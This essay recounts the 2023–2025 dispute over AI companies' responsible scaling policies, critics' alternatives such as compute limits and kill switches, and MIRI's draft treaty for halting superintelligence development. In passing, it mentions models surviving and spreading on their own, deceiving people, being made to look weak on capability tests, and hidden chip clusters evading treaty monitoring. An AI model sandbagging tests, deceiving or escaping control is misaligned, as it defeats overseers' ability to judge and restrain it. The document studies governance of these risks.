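Some critics wanted supporters to state their views on a pause without being asked. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that ARC Evals' account, every RSP and every proposal for regulation should mention that a sufficiently good pause would be safer, if the writers believed it. Otherwise, influential people might never learn that so many experts considered a pause the ideal solution. Another commenter objected that this would hurt the cause, just as requiring scientists to say that ending capitalism would solve climate change would hurt climate policy. The first replied that one can say a measure would work without campaigning for it, and can easily make both points in the same paragraph. Christiano's post did much the same, which suggests that someone with his reputation could be candid without serious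 consequences, though a junior adviser in Washington may have had more to lose.

Some evidence suggested that people in such positions held back. A commenter who had spoken to policy staff while assessing grants said that they tended to emphasise AI-designed bioweapons because officials found that danger easier to take seriously. He guessed that many of the staff worried more about AI taking control. They were also wary of inexperienced newcomers, who might present a good proposal badly and spoil its chances for everyone else. He did not call any of this lying, because the staff did believe that bioweapons were a danger, but he feared that officials would never hear a serious warning from the people best placed to give one.

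Company heads had also been less explicit about the risks in Senate testimony than elsewhere. At a hearing in May 2023, a senator reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then turned the question to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cited this exchange as a reason why Leahy and Alfour distrusted the companies, though he did not share their position. He added that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe on a podcast but not in his Senate testimony.

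These examples concern candour about the danger, though the heads of the leading companies had signed a public statement on extinction risk that spring. The examples do not show that anyone was concealing a wish to stop. The essay relied on private conversations for that claim, and readers could not check them. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, protested that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without very strong evidence, because such accusations stop the two sides from taking each other's arguments at face value. Even some readers who agreed with the call for openness thought the phrase "personal gain" was unfair to people who wanted influence to prevent a catastrophe.

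### Making a moratorium look extreme

Leahy and Alfour also complained that developers used scaling policies to make a moratorium look extreme, and gave Amodei as an example. He had discussed Anthropic's policy on 6 October in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). He placed people who want to build and release AI as fast as possible at one extreme and people who find the technology frightening at the other, and described a pause or an indefinite stop as the most extreme version of the second group's view. He said he had some sympathy with that group, but "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

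The essay described his remarks accurately, although it left out the sympathy. Its framing places Anthropic's policy between two extremes, so anyone who wants a moratorium must first explain why a moratorium is not extreme. Leahy and Alfour said that companies racing to build AGI used this argument against them whenever they spoke to people about a halt. They directed so much anger at RSP supporters who agreed with them about the danger because they thought each respected researcher who praised the policies made it easier for companies to dismiss a moratorium.

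ARC Evals had used milder language than Amodei. Another critic of the policies first claimed that ARC Evals had portrayed moratorium supporters as extreme. When a reader asked for the passage, he admitted that "extreme" was his own word and rewrote the sentence to say that ARC implied they were unrealistic. Greenblatt argued that calling something a pragmatic middle ground does not rule out a better option. Joe Collman, another commenter, accepted the logic but thought readers would take the phrase to suggest that a pause was not worth discussing. He added that a practical measure is not pragmatic if it predictably leads to more risk, and that ARC Evals had not compared the risks of the alternatives. Greenblatt then softened his claim and agreed that ARC Evals should have said the choice was not obvious.

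Other commenters thought Leahy and Alfour owed the companies some thanks. One argued that campaigners constantly quoted company heads who acknowledged the danger of extinction, and that their job would be much harder if Meta and Nvidia led the field and dismissed the danger as science fiction. Another doubted this, because he thought prominent people had started to take the risk seriously when they saw what the models could do, and would have done so at the same level of capability no matter who had built them. Someone with experience in animal advocacy questioned the essay's strategy, arguing that successful social movements have needed both people who compromise inside the political system and people who make radical demands outside it.

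### The word "responsible"

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote on 17 October that "responsible scaling" sounded as if the lobbyists behind "clean coal" had invented it. Miotti and Wasil opened their chapter on the policies with his remark. The comparison is a charge of safety-washing, Leahy and Alfour's term for what others were doing with Christiano's idea.

In a comment on his own post, one writer worried that the public would take the phrase "responsible scaling" to mean that companies were pressing ahead with AI as safely as possible. In his view, they were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate. A later critic noted that Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, and read it as allowing the company to go on scaling as long as its own staff and trustees did not consider that risk too high. The critic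 argued that calling this responsible assumed that someone could manage the risks of further scaling, and drew attention away from efforts to prevent the harms that AI was already causing.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano conceded much of this. He wrote that the name might be wrong, and that it would be bad if it gave people a false sense of security, or looked like an attempt to. He had already granted that a company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction was not behaving responsibly. But he also thought the word "responsible" had an advantage, because a company that claims to be responsible has to defend the claim, and critics can embarrass it when it fails.

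Renaming the policies would meet Tegmark's objection, and supporters would lose very little by it. It would not satisfy critics who thought that, under any title, the policies misled readers by presenting levels, thresholds and safeguards as if the safeguards had been shown to be enough. Judging that complaint requires looking at what the policies contained.

### Comparison with other dangerous industries

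Siméon Campos made the most detailed case on this point. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies. He argued from risk management, comparing ARC Evals' outline of a good policy with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. He suggested improvements as well as raising objections.

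| Part of a scaling policy | Nearest step in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Decide how much risk is acceptable | Any statement of likelihood |
| Protections and evaluation | Analyse the risks and compare them with the acceptable level | A systematic search for risks, including those from combinations of capabilities |
| Response | Choose measures that bring the risk down to that level | A way to tell whether the measures are sufficient |
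| Accountability | Monitor, review and report | Reports to the people at risk before the company takes the risk |

He considered the first gap the most serious. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive and spread by itself in the real world. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand. If an unlikely event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. ARC Evals' threshold for bioweapons had the same problem. A model would cross it by bringing most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the threshold was set at most of them and whether 10 per cent would be acceptable. He saw no way to answer without an agreed level of risk, such as a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity.

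Nuclear regulators do state such a level. The American regulator requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to at most once in 10,000 years, and the best plants now operating do about a hundred times better. Campos acknowledged that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model. But he pointed out that the nuclear industry began estimating such probabilities in the 1970s, when it understood its own accidents poorly, and that this made it more careful.

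He tried to supply a number himself by asking forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Several answers were above 1 per cent, and some were as high as 5 per cent. These guesses from a small group of acquaintances deserve little weight as a measurement, but they show why he thought the missing figure mattered. A company that published anything like 5 per cent could hardly have called its plan responsible.

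His next concern was that a company that tests only for dangers it has already thought of will miss accidents like Chernobyl, which the engineers there had not thought possible, and Fukushima, where several things went wrong at once. Miotti and Wasil went further, arguing that testing for dangerous capabilities works only with a complete list of those capabilities and of the scenarios in which they matter. They thought it a mistake even to try to write one, because people regularly discover new abilities in AI systems long after the systems have reached millions of users.

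Both critiques attacked the exception that ARC Evals allowed when a developer thinks its rivals are reckless. Campos called it the white knight clause and said it killed commitments, because no company sees itself as the villain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say they needed to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, he argued, and Meta would say it was preventing a concentration of power. He gave Anthropic credit for adopting only a weakened version of the clause, but he did not think any company should decide by itself to raise the risk for everyone else.

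Miotti and Wasil objected most strongly to where the policies placed the burden of proof. They argued that a company in a high-risk industry must normally show that a project is safe before it begins, whereas under an RSP development continues until someone shows that a model is dangerous. This fairly describes the default in Anthropic's policy, but they went too far in adding that a developer could continue until there was clear evidence that its models already had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic meant its tests to give warning well before then. Christiano also noted that Anthropic's preliminary guidance for ASL-4 called for "an affirmative case for safety", which is what Miotti and Wasil wanted, although the company could reach that level before it had to produce one.

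They were also wrong to say that a developer with a dangerous model need not specify what it would do. Anthropic's policy did specify this, including locking away the weights. Campos made a better version of the objection, arguing that because the general framework allowed for strict policies, its supporters could defend it by describing a strict one while companies adopted weak ones under the same name. Supporters often answered that a first version would improve. Campos asked for an example of an industry that had raised its standards substantially within about five years. Aviation had taken decades, with improvements following repeated crashes.

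Supporters made little effort to show that the existing policies were sufficient. One, replying to Campos, agreed that they were not and said nobody was arguing about that. The important question was whether adopting RSPs now would make it easier to pass better rules later. Campos thought the risks would grow before governments could pass a weak rule and then replace it. If Campos was right, a weak first version could do lasting damage even if it was better than nothing.

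Christiano welcomed criticism of specific failures, because it could push developers to improve and persuade governments to require more than the companies had promised. He asked critics to remember that having an RSP was much better than having none. A commenter who had helped to draft Anthropic's tests warned that if critics attacked only the companies that published their plans, the rest would learn to say as little as possible. He suggested that anyone criticising an RSP should also name the prominent developers that did not have one, and say that they were worse.

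### A limit on training compute

Miotti and Wasil offered governments a three-part alternative. The first part was a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only place in the world where anyone could work on the most advanced AI. In this secure, closed facility, scientists from every member country would study how to control powerful systems before building them. The second part was a global limit on training compute, initially 10²⁴ operations, which they described as roughly the size of ChatGPT. That is a tenth of the threshold PauseAI proposed a year later. MAGIC would adjust the limit as better algorithms did more with the same computing power.

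The third part applied to systems below this limit but above a lower "danger threshold". A company could build one only if it first convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. The company might have to show that it understood how the system reached its conclusions, or that the system could not deceive people on its own initiative. Smaller systems, which make up the great majority of AI projects, would be unaffected. Governments would also set up a "kill switch", meaning the staff and direct lines to companies needed to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly. They would test it in regular drills, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

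Miotti and Wasil admitted that experts did not yet know how to show that an advanced system was safe, so the middle band would have been closed in practice until someone found out. Hubinger's plan also depended on a safety test that nobody could yet write, but he would have let companies scale until their models might be capable of taking control. Miotti and Wasil wanted the test first because they did not trust anyone to recognise in time that models had reached that point.

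The plan was open to the objections that Karnofsky and Christiano had raised against partial pauses. It limited training runs but not chip production. It would also have started in one country, perhaps with a US executive order, which was almost exactly Karnofsky's example of a bad pause. Miotti and Wasil intended this stage to be short. They wanted a treaty ready for a second summit six months after Bletchley and signed by most major AI powers within a year. They cited a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, as evidence of public support: 74 per cent of British respondents wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities.

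### ControlAI at Bletchley

ControlAI was formed in October 2023 for the summit. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that the major companies had united behind policies that looked cautious but would let them scale without limits. The group hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London. A screen on it showed Christiano giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover and Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

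The campaign was anonymous at first, but by the time of the argument over Leahy and Alfour's essay, its website named Miotti as director and disclosed that he also worked at Conjecture. Peter Barnett pointed out the change in a comment on the essay. Neyman, who had criticised the group for its anonymity, thought that the video was probably an attack on Christiano and that the campaign should have asked for his consent. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with quoting him accurately, but worried that passers-by would think he agreed with the slogan. Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano of silence, yet a campaign run by one of their colleagues relied on his public statements to show how serious the danger was.

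ControlAI claims considerable success for the campaign. It says that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies, and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to use the term even when asked about it directly. It also takes credit for a speech in which he recognised AI as a major extinction risk. No other evidence shows how far the campaign caused any of this. By contrast, *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written shortly afterwards, describes the push for the leading companies to publish safety policies as one of the event's real achievements, and reports that all the biggest ones did so, "even Meta".

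*Taking control* had said that an adequate summit would require governments to agree in principle that they must act quickly to limit further scaling. ControlAI does not list any such agreement among its achievements. The campaign may have kept the companies' preferred phrase out of the communiqué, but the summit spread the practice to more companies, and no government proposed the limit on training compute.

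## Autumn 2023: support with conditions attached

Some critics thought scaling policies far too weak but still wanted companies to write them. They offered support, or at least less opposition, if the companies and their allies made certain changes. These changes differed from critic to critic, and some were so demanding that they would have amounted to a pause.

### An F for every company

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, from capability scaling to controls on training data. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies* graded their answers against the government's own list of good practices. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent, and Google DeepMind scored 75. Anthropic lost marks mainly because it seemed to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data.

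Nate Soares would have given every company an F. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical work toward smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. The grades differ so much because the Leverhulme reviewers checked whether companies had done what the government asked, while Soares considered whether the companies' policies made it acceptable to continue.

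He added that some companies deserved a much higher F than others. He put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic seemed, from its policy, to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously. DeepMind and Microsoft came well behind, then Amazon, and Meta last. Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal and doubted that anyone could learn much from the documents alone. For example, if one company pays up to $15,000 for a report of a security flaw and another pays up to $20,000, the difference hardly matters. Gray thought a proper assessment would require looking at the companies' track records and other statements.

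Soares still thought it good for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause, as a first step toward not approaching the danger at all. He also thought capability evaluations were at worst harmless, and that they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary and slow the race a little in the meantime.

### Reversing the default

Soares worried most that developers scaled by default and that even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping. He would have found the situation much less dire if they had promised not to increase capabilities or computing power unless they really needed to, and had listed the signs of such a need.

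If a company tests its newest model and finds nothing alarming, Anthropic's policy allows it to train a larger one. Under Soares's default, the company would not do so, because a clean test result does not create a need for a more capable model. This default gives scaling policies some protection they otherwise lack against tests that miss a danger.

Soares did not specify which needs would count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the companies' policies after the summit, suggested some that might: a rival that is far ahead, safety research that requires a stronger model, or proof that the next model will be safe. From ASL-4 onward, he wanted companies to justify taking the risk as well as show their precautions. But counting a rival's progress as a need brings back the exception that Campos called the white knight clause. Soares's reversal would therefore restrain companies much more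 if someone other than the companies decided which needs count.

He thought governments had more important things to do than collect policies. They should:

- set limits on companies' computing power and, more generally, on capabilities;
- centralise and monitor chips;
- halt the development of better chips indefinitely;
- set up independent risk assessments;
- prepare a plan for what to do at the brink.

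He proposed that panels of independent actuaries do the risk assessments, so that nobody would have to take a company's word that it was being careful enough. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether a company may continue. In theory, they could also charge the company an insurance premium and immediately pay the money to the people it puts at risk.

Soares thought governments needed a plan for the brink because any conditional pause might not last. A leading company's tests might show that it cannot proceed safely while small research groups are close behind. If the company stops and has no quick solution, the pause lasts only until one of those groups catches up.

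He also disagreed with Hubinger about requiring companies to show that they understand their models. He thought regulators would find such evidence very hard to judge. He would drop the requirement if it interfered at all with a complete and lasting halt, which was his real aim. MIRI later built its strategy around such a halt.

### The critics' conditions

Other critics wanted more from the companies and from the people who promoted their policies.

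| Condition | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Say openly that a halt would be better | Officials assume that experts consider the policies sufficient |
| Choose a less reassuring name | The public hears that scaling is already responsible |
| Name specific tests and specific consequences | A company decides afterwards what a bad result means |
| Make developers prove safety | Scaling continues because nobody has yet found a danger |
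| Give outsiders oversight of amendments | A company weakens a promise when it becomes expensive |
| Call for binding law | Governments accept voluntary promises as a substitute |

In a comment on Hubinger's essay, Akash Wasil, who had co-written ControlAI's paper, asked supporters of scaling policies to be more open. He said he would have been more sympathetic if they had said they would welcome a moratorium or a global limit on compute, and that scaling policies might be useful in the meantime. He argued that the chance of a moratorium depends partly on what respected groups say about it, so calling it unrealistic makes it less likely.

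Campos wanted each scaling policy to begin by stating that the company had made its commitments alone, in the middle of a race, that nobody could show they were sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The policy would then point to the rules that the company did consider sufficient.

Joe Collman suggested that each company publish several versions of its scaling policy, including one it would follow alone and one it would follow under an international agreement. He thought something had gone wrong if the two were identical, because a company can accept much stricter rules when its rivals must obey them too. Hubinger, who said he was no lawyer, thought antitrust law currently made this impossible without an exemption from the White House. Another commenter thought the companies should go ahead and fight any case in court. Hubinger's objection seems stronger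 against a private deal between competitors than against a company publishing the rules it would like governments to impose on everyone.

### Other names for the policies

A new name was the cheapest of these changes. In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, a dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, listed what he thought the existing name wrongly implied: that the speed of scaling is what matters most, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. Critics proposed several replacements:

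- **Voluntary Safety Commitments.** Campos wanted a name that did not assume scaling would continue and that made clear the promises were no basis for regulation.
- **Conditional Pause Commitments.** Habryka wanted companies to state when they would stop and when they would resume, so that others could criticise the conditions. Mowshowitz later listed this among the names he would accept.
- **Responsible Training and Deployment Policy.** Collman wanted to remove "scaling", because whether to scale was the question. A "responsible fishing policy", he noted, implies that the fishing will go on.
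- **AGI Scaling Policy.** James Payor, writing on Twitter, thought this would be more honest, because "responsible" suggested there was no reason to just stop.

Greenblatt preferred Habryka's name to the original but pointed out that it leaves out safeguards, even though a company's need to pause depends on them. He also doubted that the name mattered much. OpenAI was already calling its planned document a Risk-Informed Development Policy, reasoning that capabilities can rise dramatically without much more scale. None of the critics' names became standard, but METR now calls the whole class "frontier AI safety policies". This drops both disputed words, though "safety policy" may reassure people just as much.

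### Tests and proof

Wasil said a good policy might list five tests for ten dangerous capabilities and specify what would follow from each result. In his hypothetical example, a company stops scaling if its model scores above 20 on one deception test, and resumes only when the model scores below 10 on a more conservative test. He also wanted evidence that the tests would work and a way to deal with rivals that published a vague policy or none.

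A defender of Anthropic replied that writing such a policy was an unsolved problem and that nobody could have produced much better commitments. Wasil thought that he could, given a week or two and a few advisers, though he admitted that Anthropic might find the result too burdensome. But he also thought that nobody could yet write a good enough policy. His condition for supporting the policies thus became an argument for a halt, and he said supporters should tell governments that a pause might need to last for decades and should help build the institutions for one.

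Others saw a danger in asking for exact tests too early. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that people under pressure for results would fill the gaps with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". Hubinger left a blank in his own plan for a similar reason, since he thought companies could easily game any test of understanding written in 2023.

As a solution, Collman suggested that a policy could state what a future test had to establish and name the people who must approve it, such as any two of the researchers David Krueger, Wei Dai and Abram Demski. The company could not pass that point until they agreed. This would give outsiders a veto over the company's most important product, a much larger concession than a list of tests.

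Habryka worried instead that a fixed test would commit everyone to letting a company scale once the company had learned to pass it. Greenblatt thought researchers could probably build tests to rule out ASL-4 capabilities, though he was less sure the tests would stay reliable under heavy pressure to make a model look weak. He agreed that it was much harder to write a test showing that a dangerous model was safe enough to use.

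The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's policy contained a real condition for stopping. Habryka and Wasil thought it did not, because to continue past the ASL-3 threshold Anthropic mainly had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and improve its security, which it could do at any time regardless of how its models behaved. Hubinger answered that the security requirement could cause a pause on its own, because a company that had not finished the work would have to stop. Wasil later said he had moved somewhat toward thinking the security commitments were concrete, citing a prediction market that gave Anthropic a 35 per cent chance of pausing for at least a month because of them.

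He wanted ARC Evals to say publicly that developers should provide positive evidence of safety, in keeping with his and Miotti's objection about the burden of proof. One commenter replied that nobody knew which kinds of AI system were safe or what a proof would look like, so applying the rule literally would ban AI development. Another was inclined to accept the rule but worried that researchers might need larger models to gather the evidence required to permit them.

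The first objection matters little to someone who already wants a halt, but more to a government that wants some development to continue, because its officials would have to decide what counts as proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) later made the same demand.

### Amendments and law

Christiano had already asked for independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz wanted oversight only of changes that weakened a commitment, so that a company could strengthen its policy freely. He accepted that companies might then be more reluctant to make commitments.

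Habryka doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could restrain the company, because a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule it and Anthropic had not said how large. Greenblatt counted on the Trust to hold Anthropic to account. He believed, without being certain, that the Trust had to approve changes to the policy, but the board only had to consult it. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but that people could easily get the impression it had bound itself.

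Anthropic partly met the condition about law. At Bletchley, Dario Amodei said RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped governments would turn the best parts of these policies into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight. The philosopher Toby Ord found this very helpful, because much of the criticism was based on the assumption that the policies would replace regulation. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would remove a lot of the anxiety by saying the same thing consistently, including in the policy itself.

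Amodei did not retract his podcast remark, made less than a month earlier, that a pause was an extreme position. His speech answered critics who feared that companies would resist regulation, but it did less to satisfy those who wanted companies to admit that a halt would be safer.

### The Future of Life Institute's alternative

Two days before the summit, the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter, proposed writing several of these conditions into law. Its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) compared 17 proposals on 12 criteria. Anthropic's RSP met five, PauseAI's proposal met 11, and Yudkowsky's plan to shut everything down met all 12. The institute's own policy met 11, missing only the criterion for limits on compute.

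The scores exaggerate how much the documents differ in quality. The institute chose the criteria, and a company has no power to create a national register or an international regulator. Four of Anthropic's five ticks were for not exempting open-source models, language models or military systems, and for not advocating the replacement of humanity by AI. The fifth was for proposing specific safety measures, even if nobody could enforce them. The comparison does show that much of what the institute wanted required more than a voluntary policy.

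The institute borrowed Anthropic's safety levels but gave the decisions to public authorities:

| Level | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capability | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ operations of training compute, a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | A national authority approves the safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set limit |
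| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ operations, or the potential to enable AGI | An international agency approves the safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its specifications, including human control and alignment with human values |

Either kind of trigger was enough to place a model in a level. Until the international agency existed, ASL-4 systems would need approval from the UN Security Council. Developers of models above ASL-1 would be liable for harm those models contributed to, even if someone had stolen the weights.

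While governments put these rules in place, the Future of Life Institute wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet them. Read literally, this would have covered many models already on sale, because ASL-2 models needed an audit by a public authority. The demand for a formal proof would have blocked models at ASL-4 indefinitely, since nobody knew how to prove that a model shared human values. Yet the document ends by calling for a halt to training ever-larger models until they meet reasonable standards, rather than a pause on AI.

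Like Hubinger's plan, this proposal relies on capability levels and ends in regulation. The main difference is that Hubinger would let companies continue under their own policies until the law is in place, while the institute would make them wait for it.

### Defending an ideal policy

The only real responsible scaling policy was Anthropic's, which Habryka thought had no real force. Like Campos, he complained that supporters defended it by describing a much better policy that nobody had published. He and Wasil called this a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. Wasil feared that officials would overestimate what companies had promised. Collman thought a policy that governments wrongly considered adequate would be much worse than one that was plainly inadequate.

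Hubinger replied that he was openly describing how things could go well, because people need a clear picture of success to work toward it. He shared the worry about inadequate policies and said he had written the essay partly because he wanted the public to scrutinise them. He preferred not to discuss Anthropic's policy in detail under a post about RSPs in general. He was glad other people were making stronger demands, and denied thinking that RSPs were enough on their own.

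This is a fair defence of an essay about what advocates should aim for, but it leaves open how much support the existing policy deserved, which Habryka and Wasil wanted to know. Hubinger had also helped draft that policy, so readers were likely to take praise for the general idea as praise for Anthropic's version.

### When an endorsement lowers the risk

A simple calculation can show why the gap between the ideal policy and the actual one matters. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance of a halt and *q* the chance that companies adopt good policies if there is no halt. The risk of catastrophe is *h* under a halt, *s* under good policies and *n* under neither. The total risk is then:

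R = p·h + (1 − p)[q·s + (1 − q)·n]

Suppose that *h* is 1 per cent and *n* is 20 per cent. Suppose also that an influential group endorses scaling policies, which lowers the chance of a halt, *p*, from 5 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of good policies, *q*, from 30 to 40 per cent.

| Risk under good policies (*s*) | Total risk without the endorsement | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.9% | 12.3% |
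| 19% | 18.8% | 18.9% |

The endorsement is clearly worthwhile if good policies reduce the risk from 20 per cent to 2, but it does slight harm if they reduce it only to 19, because it gives up some chance of a halt for almost no reduction in risk. The benefit and harm balance when the remaining risk, *s*, is about 18 per cent.

The 2 per cent row corresponds to Christiano's tenfold reduction. Greenblatt thought a fivefold reduction was more plausible, which would make *s* 4 per cent and still easily favour endorsement. But both men were thinking of policies much better than Anthropic's first, so their figures for *s* do not justify endorsing that one.

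Even so, with these numbers, a policy that removes only a tenth of the risk is roughly good enough to endorse, so critics have to show more than that the policies are weak. Their case is stronger if a halt is a real possibility and endorsements make it much less likely. If *p* falls from 30 per cent to 15 while *q* rises as before, the total risk increases from 10.5 to 11.0 per cent, even though good policies still bring the risk down to 2. Two people can therefore agree about how good the policies are and still disagree about endorsing them, if one of them thinks a halt is much more achievable.

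The critics' conditions would change these numbers. Saying openly that a halt would be better and choosing a less reassuring name would limit the fall in *p*. Better tests, a burden of proof on developers and oversight of amendments would lower *s*. Binding law would raise *q*, because companies could no longer opt out.

In the model, a halt and good policies are alternatives, whereas Hubinger expected good policies to produce a halt. Every halt carries the same low risk, although Karnofsky feared that a fragile partial pause might do harm. Because *n* is fixed, the model excludes the possibility that a weak policy improves a company's reputation and helps it to scale faster. It also omits the downsides of a halt, including delayed benefits from AI.

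In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt suggested withholding full endorsement of Anthropic's policy until the company had worked out its tests and safeguards for ASL-4. He gave it about a 60 per cent chance of doing so within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed with the figure but was very worried about the other 40 per cent, in which the policy would have reduced the pressure on Anthropic and then come to nothing. He expected that by then so many careers in AI safety would depend on good relations with the companies that his objections would have little influence. Both men wanted safety staff at the companies to write down in advance what would make them publicly resign.

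Greenblatt later reviewed the dialogue and said he had become somewhat more cynical. He wished he had said that companies probably would not pause on their own, and that voluntary policies could therefore help only by building consensus or encouraging work on safeguards.

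## 2024 and 2025: turning to governments and leaving company policies aside

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen technology companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and potentially to halt development if they could not keep the risks below them. In effect, they were promising scaling policies. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* that the companies would largely accomplish one of the safety movement's key goals if they followed through. It advised the movement to put most of its political energy elsewhere and called for binding law. Some groups that wanted a halt had already turned to governments. Over the next two years they produced a treaty, bills and public statements, and said very little about scaling policies.

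### MIRI puts a treaty first

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over the technical research it was known for. Its first policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and in 2023 officials and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought the effort would very probably fail, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. One staff member disagreed and expected that influencing decision makers at AI companies would achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

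In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy. It wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it intended to say so bluntly. In its view, many other organisations were already bargaining and building coalitions, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. MIRI also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it believed that officials would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Otherwise, it expected the usual political process to produce only "ineffective compromises".

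Hubinger and Christiano had expected modest measures to make stronger ones easier to win. MIRI was less hopeful about politics but offered no evidence for its view. It acknowledged that it was new to this work and probably making mistakes.

MIRI also made a smaller request, asking companies as well as governments to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous development if they ever decided to. A scaling policy names the test results that would make one company stop, whereas the off-switch would create the means to stop every company at once and leave the decision to stop for later. Soares had graded all the companies' policies F in 2023 but welcomed their attempts to name conditions for pausing. MIRI's communications strategy does not mention such conditions.

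A reader asked what a cap on large training runs would achieve, since researchers improve algorithms mostly through small experiments that it would not restrict. He thought the cap would less than double the time available. MIRI's communications manager replied that officials who really understood the problem could adapt the rules, and that even a little extra time might allow people to enhance human intelligence to speed up progress on alignment. She also called the policy proposals an incredible long shot.

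### How the draft agreement would work

MIRI's Technical Governance Team gave a fuller answer in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would leave existing models in use but limit the training of new ones:

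| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The treaty would cap training compute below what many existing models used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit.

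To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade monitoring quite easily, but it would struggle to train a banned model.

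This margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same margin, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, and would end up monitoring home computers. A single discovery could also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress.

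The treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or that makes the treaty harder to verify. Its drafters admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods that might come from banned research.

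Finding existing chips would require sales records, satellite images, electricity data and inspections. A large data centre uses as much power as a small city, but so do some factories, so inspectors might have to check that no aluminium smelter had been secretly converted into a data centre by visiting every one. The drafters did not want to rely on owners to declare their chips, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

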